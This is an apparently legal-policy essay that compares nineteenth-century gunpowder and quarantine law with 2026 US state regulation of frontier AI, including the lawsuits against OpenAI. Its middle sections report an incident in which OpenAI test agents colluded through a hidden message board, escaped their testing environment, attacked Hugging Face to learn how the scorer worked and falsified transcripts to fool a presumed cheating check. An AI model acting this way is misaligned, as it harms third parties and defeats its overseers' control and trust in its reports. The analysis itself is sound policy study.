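The companies also hire their own auditors, whereas the explosives inspectors had to be independent of the trade. That independence would be hard to copy for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that train them or own shares in them. The accord has no penalties either. It is closer to the agreement that alkali manufacturers reached on condensing acid gas before Parliament made their 95 per cent figure compulsory.

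### What counts as an accident

SB 53 requires reports of fewer kinds of incident than the Explosives Act, which covered even fires that hurt nobody. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

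An attack in July 2026 shows what such a list can leave out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a testing environment. They spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the rule on loss of control would not have applied. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the rule on deception, depending on what the agents did to its monitoring and how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

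A reporting deadline also helps only if the company notices the incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has told the attorney general's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but refused to give the details and answered subpoenas largely with public material. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

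If the figure of 80 is right, most of these events would be comparable to a fire that hurt nobody. The Home Secretary could hold a public investigation into such a fire, but California's attorney general has had to seek information through subpoenas and a lawsuit.

### Public nuisance returns

The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed that lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint relies on the state's unfair competition statute and on a Civil Code section that lets public officers end a public nuisance. Its caption cites neither SB 53 nor any other law about AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and, as Boone reports, give up the profits from the practices Bonta considers dangerous.

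Chief Justice Holt's test for a powder nuisance was "apparent danger, or mischief already done". Bonta can meet the second part by proving the attack on Hugging Face, but he will need evidence of apparent danger to restrict models that have not yet harmed anyone. The complaint offers later attacks as that evidence, including one in which agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's systems.

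Bonta also accuses OpenAI of carelessness. According to the complaint, the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. These allegations make the suit easier to win, because the court could find OpenAI negligent without deciding whether a careful company may train such models at all. New York's judges disagreed over a similar question about a careful powder merchant.

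OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Shaw, too, was warier of restricting a single owner than of restricting every owner along a shore. But a nuisance suit is always against a particular defendant, and no other laboratory is known to have caused the attack on Hugging Face. The objection is stronger against the remedy, because if the judge writes detailed safety rules for OpenAI, its competitors can ignore them until somebody sues them too.

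The judge would also have to decide what makes a testing environment safe enough. The Explosives Act gave a similar decision to technical experts instead of local authorities. A judge can hear expert witnesses, but they will mostly be arguing for one side.

Florida asked for more on weaker grounds. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists ten counts, from deceptive trade practices to public nuisance. In the complaint, he defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". The nuisance count concerns ChatGPT as the public uses it, and alleges that the chatbot encourages self-harm and violence, and causes addiction and cognitive decline, especially among teenagers. The final orders he requests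 do not include a halt to the development of new models.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He relied on public remarks by OpenAI's leaders in favour of slowing down, arguing in the motion that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

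When Florida asked for a court order to halt ChatGPT development, OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable models and promised to resume only with better safeguards, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The pause ended three days after the filing, on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A company can end a voluntary pause on its own judgment, without the court approval needed to lift an injunction.

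Florida's motion and complaint describe different dangers. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of American government websites and access to an Australian health portal, all by OpenAI's agents. The complaint's nuisance count is about conversations between Floridians and a chatbot. This is a difficulty for Florida because judges normally grant temporary orders to protect the kind of relief they could give at the end of a case. Uthmeier would therefore have to show how unreleased models threaten the people in his complaint.

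Courts also disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not extend that far. But in 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for interior use. Florida's claim depends partly on this dispute. California's mostly avoids it, because Bonta objects to what OpenAI did in its own research, much as a village might object to a powder mill.

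Neither state had won an order by early December. News outlets had reported no ruling on Florida's motion, and California's case was less than three weeks old.

### Licences and bans

American AI law has adopted neither of the 1875 Act's two strongest tools, which were requiring permission before work began and the power to ban an explosive altogether. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act came closest, but they would still have let developers decide whether their models were safe to release, with the state able to sue afterwards.

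In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human ability) and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026) argued that the bill would cover systems already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Congress has not passed either ban.

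The list of precursors raises the same problem as Mill's example of poisons, since an ability that could lead to superintelligence may also be useful in ordinary work. But a ban that applied only once a system was plainly superintelligent might come too late to enforce. An exemption for small experiments, like the one chemists had under the Explosives Act, would be hard to write for AI, for the same reason that the compute threshold is going out of date.

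### States, Congress and the border

California, New York and Illinois passed their laws under the police power, which states can use unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to curb state AI regulation. He argued that such regulation would stifle innovation and create a patchwork of fifty regimes that start-ups would struggle to follow, as the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* explains. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. It could not repeal those laws, because a president cannot override a state statute merely because he disagrees with it.

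Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and another attempt failed later that year. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state rules.

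Anthropic has circulated its own bill. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test is harder to meet than Holt's. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

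The patchwork argument is weak against the frontier laws in particular. They share definitions, so a company can prepare for all three states at once, although the deadlines and audit rules still differ. The argument would become stronger if each state began to amend its own version.

In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court because complete preemption did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Complete preemption exists only where Congress has taken over a subject so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law defeats particular claims.

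Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, makes a constitutional objection that does not depend on Congress. He argues that a state's police power does not extend to effects beyond its borders. A company trains one model for the whole country, so a state that controls training also controls what people elsewhere can use, even though they cannot vote in its elections. Missouri's old ban on Texas cattle had the same defect.

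The Supreme Court has rejected the broadest form of this argument. California banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld the dismissal of the industry's challenge, and all nine justices agreed that a state law is not automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. The Court was mainly concerned with laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders, and the frontier laws do not do that.

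Frazier's argument is stronger against a rule about training than against a rule about sales. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. The Court also distinguished an earlier decision against a state that had directly regulated transactions by people with no connection to it. A state would come close to that kind of regulation if it forbade a Texas company to train a model that the company never offered to anyone within the state's own borders. Requiring reports and published frameworks is much further from it, because the company remains free to train what it likes.

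Effects also cross borders in the other direction. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack a hospital's computers in Chicago, and Illinois has as much reason to guard against that as the Sands brothers' neighbours in Brooklyn had to worry about their gunpowder. If states could act only on dangers that arose and stayed within their own borders, they could do almost nothing about AI.

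The complaint about votes is weakest against California, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there and can lobby its legislature as local employers. New York and Illinois mostly regulate companies based in California. Congress represents the people of all three states, but it has so far passed neither a national safety rule for frontier models nor a law overriding the states' rules.

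## Whether the tradition justifies restricting dangerous AI development

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois make developers publish plans and report incidents but leave them free to train whatever they like. Someone who wants a state to forbid some training altogether can build an argument from the old cases:

1. People hold property and run businesses subject to the safety of the public.
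2. The state may therefore forbid a serious danger before it harms anyone, without proving that the owner was careless.
3. Some AI development poses a serious danger.
4. The proposed restriction fits that danger.
5. So the restriction wrongs no developer.

The conclusion is only that the developer has no complaint. The restriction could still be unwise, or could wrong somebody else, such as a patient waiting for a drug that the forbidden model would have helped find. The fourth premise also has to cover several requirements, because courts came to expect a police law to suit its purpose, spare owners needless loss, treat like cases alike and give people a hearing. San Francisco's laundry orders satisfied the first three premises, since fire was a serious danger in a wooden city, but they still wronged Yick Wo.

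### What old law can prove

The first two premises summarize nineteenth-century law well. Shaw let Massachusetts punish the owner of a wharf that blocked nobody, and New York's powder limit bound careful merchants as well as careless ones. A developer can accept all this and reply that it proves nothing about justice. If long use made a practice right, it would also justify the ban on selling beer that Justice Bradley upheld by quoting *salus populi*, and the jailing of free black sailors, for which South Carolina borrowed the law of quarantine.

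The best reply relies on the judges' reasoning instead of their authority. Someone who stores 5,000 pounds of powder beside houses exposes the neighbours to a risk of death without their consent, and damages paid afterwards cannot compensate those who are killed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power to make a similar point about AI, whose failures could cost more than the usual systems of compensation can pay. Kolt (2024) adds that the companies building these systems are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Allowing development and relying on lawsuits afterwards therefore works badly for the largest harms.

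This reasoning also distinguishes the powder from the sailors, who endangered nobody. But South Carolina's officials said the sailors were dangerous, and San Francisco's supervisors later said the same of the laundries. The moral case for a restriction therefore depends heavily on the evidence for the third premise.

The history is more useful against the claim that such restrictions are abnormal. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list three features of an "extraordinary" measure. It acts on harm that officials only anticipate, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. They would allow such measures but require a stronger justification.

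New York's 28-pound limit on stored gunpowder restricted people before any harm occurred, but this was normal in 1788. A legislature passed the limit in the ordinary way, and many towns had similar rules. The second mark fits cases where a criminal misuses a model, because the criminal stands between the developer and the victim. It fits much less well when an AI agent attacks somebody unprompted, because the developer is then in the position of the person storing the gunpowder.

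The history supports Kapoor and Narayanan on the third mark. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency in the two months before late July 2026. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. These restrictions are closer to the supervisors' veto over laundries than to a weight limit that a shopkeeper could check with scales.

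### A danger without a record

At the Sands brothers' first trial, only one witness had ever heard of a gunpowder magazine exploding. Nobody can give even that much evidence about an AI catastrophe. Towns knew what an exploding barrel of gunpowder did to a house when they limited how much could be stored, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, with no record of past accidents to support them.

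Some of those judgements are alarming. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

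Franzen's (2026) column *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* cites Hubinger's figure, but Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. His essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom and discusses the forecasts of the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three.

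AI experts disagree more about the danger of AI than Livingston and Spencer did about the Brooklyn powder. People inside the laboratories see models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But nobody can check a forecast of an event that has never happened, and people who work together can share the same mistake. LeCun is starting an AI company, so he has an interest in the answer too. Harlan's opinion in *Jacobson* would let a legislature choose between rival experts, but the legislature could still believe the wrong one.

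The sceptics mostly dispute extinction, which the third premise doesn't require. The lightning strike on the Nashville magazine reportedly killed three people, and no town had to show that powder might destroy the whole city before limiting it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls extinction by 2030 a fantasy but insists that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. The events of 2026 provide much better evidence for dangers on the scale of an industrial accident than for extinction.

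In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep apart found one another through a shared store of software packages. They set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

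About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR found that the main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the test's answers, as Nolan's early report had said. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

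The three investigators had less freedom than Majendie's inspectors. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they call those tools unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing. Still, the investigators saw more than a thousand transcripts, and the main events are hard to doubt.

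The second premise does not depend on fault. A sceptic could blame the attack on a faulty test and weak barriers, and that would be a good defence to a charge of bad intent, but a gunpowder magazine with a faulty door is still dangerous. The attack shows that a large group of agents can escape, organise themselves and break into a stranger's computers without being told to. It shows much less about whether agents could overthrow a government. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one.

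The third premise is therefore well supported for serious accidents, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, but still contested for extinction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to Kapoor and Narayanan setting some risks aside as speculative. The objection is fair, because a danger can be real before anyone has measured it, but a less certain danger justifies a weaker restriction. The July attack can justify stronger barriers, inspectors and perhaps licences, while a permanent ban would need better evidence of something far worse.

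Christiano's figure also covers the whole industry, so a regulator cannot tell from it how much of the risk comes from one company's next training run, or how much would remain if that company stopped and its rivals carried on.

### No safe distance

New York could make its gunpowder much safer by moving it to an island. Moving a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not make them safer, because anyone who copies them can run them anywhere. This is Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to controlling the spread of AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. To keep a dangerous ability rare, governments would have to restrict more and more research, and one cheaper training method could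 defeat the effort.

This objection is strong against controls that begin after release, but weaker against controls on training, because the developer still holds the weights then and the largest runs need many specialised chips in one place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments could refuse to let a company accumulate those chips if it broke safety rules. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that this control will weaken as training becomes more efficient.

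A stolen model is more like an infection than like gunpowder because it can spread. Quarantine rarely kept cholera out for good, but it could delay the disease and give a town time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could likewise give defenders time.

The first task would be to prevent theft. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which could take six to twelve months, though he admits that few people share his view. Such a pause fits the danger closely because it has a stated purpose and would end once security improved.

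Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding weaknesses in their software, and suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that the internet became safer mainly through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without restrictions on who could own a computer.

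London's experience suggests combining resilience with restriction. Its builders had to put up thick party walls, which made the city more resilient, and its merchants had to obey a powder limit. Relying on resilience also changes who pays for protection. Shaw would have put that cost on the owner of the powder. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that their approach puts no costs on AI companies, but a hospital then has to pay for protection against a danger somebody else created, unless taxpayers cover it.

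### Powder for defence

Chief Justice Holt said that gunpowder was necessary for the defence of the kingdom, and Parliament wanted to encourage the trade. Restrictions on AI can weaken defenders too. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to fight back and turned to Chinese ones. The federal government had made American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release.

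New York dealt with a similar problem by letting merchants store their gunpowder in a public magazine. The AI equivalent would give hospitals and security firms controlled access to a restricted model. Holt did not think that usefulness excused danger, and the country lost little by restricting where gunpowder was kept, because the owner could store it somewhere else. Usefulness is a better argument for an AI developer, who cannot make a dangerous model safe by training it in a remote place.

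Public welfare can also be a reason to support development. The Federalist Society's *The Police Power, Good Governing, and Big Tech* traces the broad reading of the police power to the age of steam, when states wanted the growth that canals and harbours would bring. A state with the power to promote general welfare has to consider the new medicines AI might produce as well as the accidents it might cause. Rodriguez, who favours a broad power, agrees that a government acting against harm has to weigh benefits as well as costs.

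Suppose, with invented figures, that a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. Expected deaths are 0.001 × 10 million, or 10,000. If the finished model would save 5,000 lives through better medicine, a legislature that counted only lives would stop the run. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, expected deaths fall to 1,000, and the legislature would allow it. Experts disagree about the real chance by far more than a factor of ten, so a legislature cannot use this calculation to settle whether to ban a model.

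Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, and a year's work on safeguards would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. Waiting would prevent 9,000 expected deaths, while at most 5,000 people would die whom the model would have saved that year. A safeguard requirement that a developer can meet is therefore easier to defend than a ban, provided that the year's work does reduce the risk.

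Competition between countries complicates the case for restriction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the leader in AI gains a growing advantage, while everyone can copy its safety discoveries, so a country that slows down loses ground and gains little safety. The article responds that historical evidence contradicts this argument. Christiano's point about theft is a more direct reply, because a rival that can steal the leader's methods will catch up anyway. But *Radical Optionality* warns that strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. As Brooklyn shows, a danger can continue across a river, beyond the area where a limit applies.

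In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". Without asking any company to slow down, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress, because no company can safely slow down alone. Boxer had found the same difficulty among powder makers in 1865, although Parliament could regulate all of those firms with one Act.

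### Research and speech

AI developers run experiments, publish papers and release code, and the First Amendment protects much of that, whereas the Sands brothers made no free speech claim for their warehouse. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

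Eugene Volokh, a scholar of free speech, told Lawfare that the first question in such a case is whether the government objects to what something communicates or to some unrelated effect. A limit on a training run targets what the finished system could do, so it resembles a limit on gunpowder. A ban on publishing a training method is much harder to defend because it targets what readers would learn.

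Salib argues that the text and images an AI system produces are not protected speech, because nobody communicates through them. If he is right, a state has more freedom to limit what a chatbot may produce, but his argument doesn't cover an engineer who publishes a paper. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring developers to make a case for a model's safety before they begin developing it, and suggests that the procedures would protect developers sufficiently even if the First Amendment covered their models. That is too confident, because the Lord Chamberlain also exercised his power over plays through a procedure, and American courts are especially suspicious of any rule that makes people ask permission before they speak.

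### Lessons other writers draw

Legal commentary on SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, compares it with several older laws. It draws on the Steamboat Acts to argue that safety rules should be precise, should be enforced by a central body of experts, and should cover use as well as construction. It uses the red flag law to warn against acting out of fear and to recommend that lawmakers revise their rules often.

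The commentary also uses two laws that Congress passed in 1906. One required truthful ingredient labels on food and drugs but not proof of safety before sale, so officials had to find dangerous goods on the market and prove the harm. The other put federal inspectors into meatpacking plants, and the largest packers came to support it after Congress agreed to have taxpayers pay for the inspections. The lessons for AI are that developers should show in advance that their systems are safe and that regulators should be independent of the industry.

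The history supports these lessons better individually than together, because some of them conflict. The red flag law was precise enough to specify sixty yards between the flag and the engine, and that precision made it obsolete. The Explosives Act eased this conflict between precision and flexibility by combining a broad definition with exact terms for each factory, which officials could amend. The lessons about evidence also conflict. The food law failed because officials had to wait for proof, while the red flag law failed because legislators acted on too little. A legislature therefore can't learn from these examples how much evidence to demand before it acts on AI.

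AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* draws a narrower lesson from early vehicle rules and asks whether regulators judge a new technology by measures they know from older ones. They did so with the motor car, which inherited limits meant for traction engines. A limit on computation may likewise seem sensible mainly because it resembles the powder laws' limits in pounds, which is a reason for caution about relying on those laws.

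According to Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, governments should deal with AI's effects, because regulating the technology itself would be like regulating the wind. Nineteenth-century safety law is mostly evidence against this. Parliament regulated gunpowder mills and Congress regulated boilers, and the rules for factories worked much better than the attempts to enforce rules in every miner's home. Unlike the wind, a frontier model also has a developer that regulators can find.

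FEE's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), by Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée, treats quarantine as the model of a proper police law. They argue that a quarantine applies to local people and is a known solution to a real threat. They doubt that laws such as SB 53 meet this standard, because the protection they give a state's own residents is diffuse. But doctors disagreed for decades about whether quarantine worked against cholera, and San Francisco's quarantine of 1900 was likely to spread plague. Frazier and Langrée's account is more accurate as a standard for courts to apply to quarantines than as a description of what health officers did.

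*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic nuclear safety rules are "quite optimistic" about adapting them to AI. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a fixed level. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful about drug-style approval, which they think would suit frontier AI badly if legislators applied it simplistically. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but *Catastrophic Liability* acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

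### Four test cases

The narrow reading of the police power (preventing injury) and the broad reading (promoting welfare) lead to the same conclusion about most restrictions on gunpowder, but less often about restrictions on AI.

Suppose a graduate student trains a small model on one machine to study how models learn to deceive. On the narrow reading, the state should leave the student alone, as the Explosives Act left alone chemists who had a small quantity of powder. Shaw allowed a rule to cover harmless wharves because it was difficult to distinguish them from harmful ones, but a test of size would easily distinguish this experiment from a frontier model. A proposal by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) to regulate large developers as companies, rather than regulate models or uses, would also exempt the student. The student has less protection under the broad reading, because a legislature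 could decide that the general welfare required a licence for all AI research, and the student would then have to rely on the First Amendment.

If the small experiment reveals a way to train a frontier model for a hundredth of the cost, the danger lies in publishing the method. Someone who reads the police power narrowly could count that as a risk of injury, but a law against publication would face the strongest free-speech objection, and other researchers might soon find the same method.

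A company planning a training run far larger than any before it has a weaker claim to be left alone. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the narrow reading supports requiring the company to prove that its barriers work and to admit inspectors before the run starts. A check at release would come too late, because OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that took part in the attack.

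The narrow reading could also support an affirmative safety rule, but only if developers had some way to satisfy it. If nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to comply, the rule is effectively a ban, and legislators should defend it as one. The broad reading would allow a state to restrict a training run for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs or electricity prices, or to subsidize the run if it decided the benefits justified doing so.

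Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is different because the developer cannot take them back. Much of the danger comes from what other people do with the model, so the developer is more like Mill's seller of poisons than someone storing gunpowder. Mill's register of buyers would not help, because anyone who downloads the weights can make perfect copies. The narrow reading therefore supports forbidding the release of a model that would give people a plainly dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a ban would prevent very little, and the fourth premise fails.

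On the broad reading, a state must also count the benefits of open models, including their use by defenders such as Hugging Face. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made a liberal case for openness and against licensing model development. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter, which Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison (2026).

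The last case is a government laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a US-led partnership that would train frontier models at highly secure sites. That security would help prevent theft but would not make the model itself safer. The narrow reading gives no reason to exempt the laboratory, because an escaped agent does the same damage no matter who trained it. The Explosives Act exempted the government's own factories, but the one at Waltham Abbey still blew up. A state could not license a federal laboratory without Congress's consent, so Congress would have to provide the inspectors.

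The broad reading makes an exemption easier to justify, because officials can count their own project as a public benefit. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on the early nuclear weapons complex and concludes that self-policing by experts is never enough.

If a government stopped a private training run and then continued it itself, it would also lose Shaw's reason for not paying compensation, because it would be doing more than ending a harmful use. If it took over a developer's model for its own use, it would owe the developer compensation and have to explain why the model was safe enough for officials to run.
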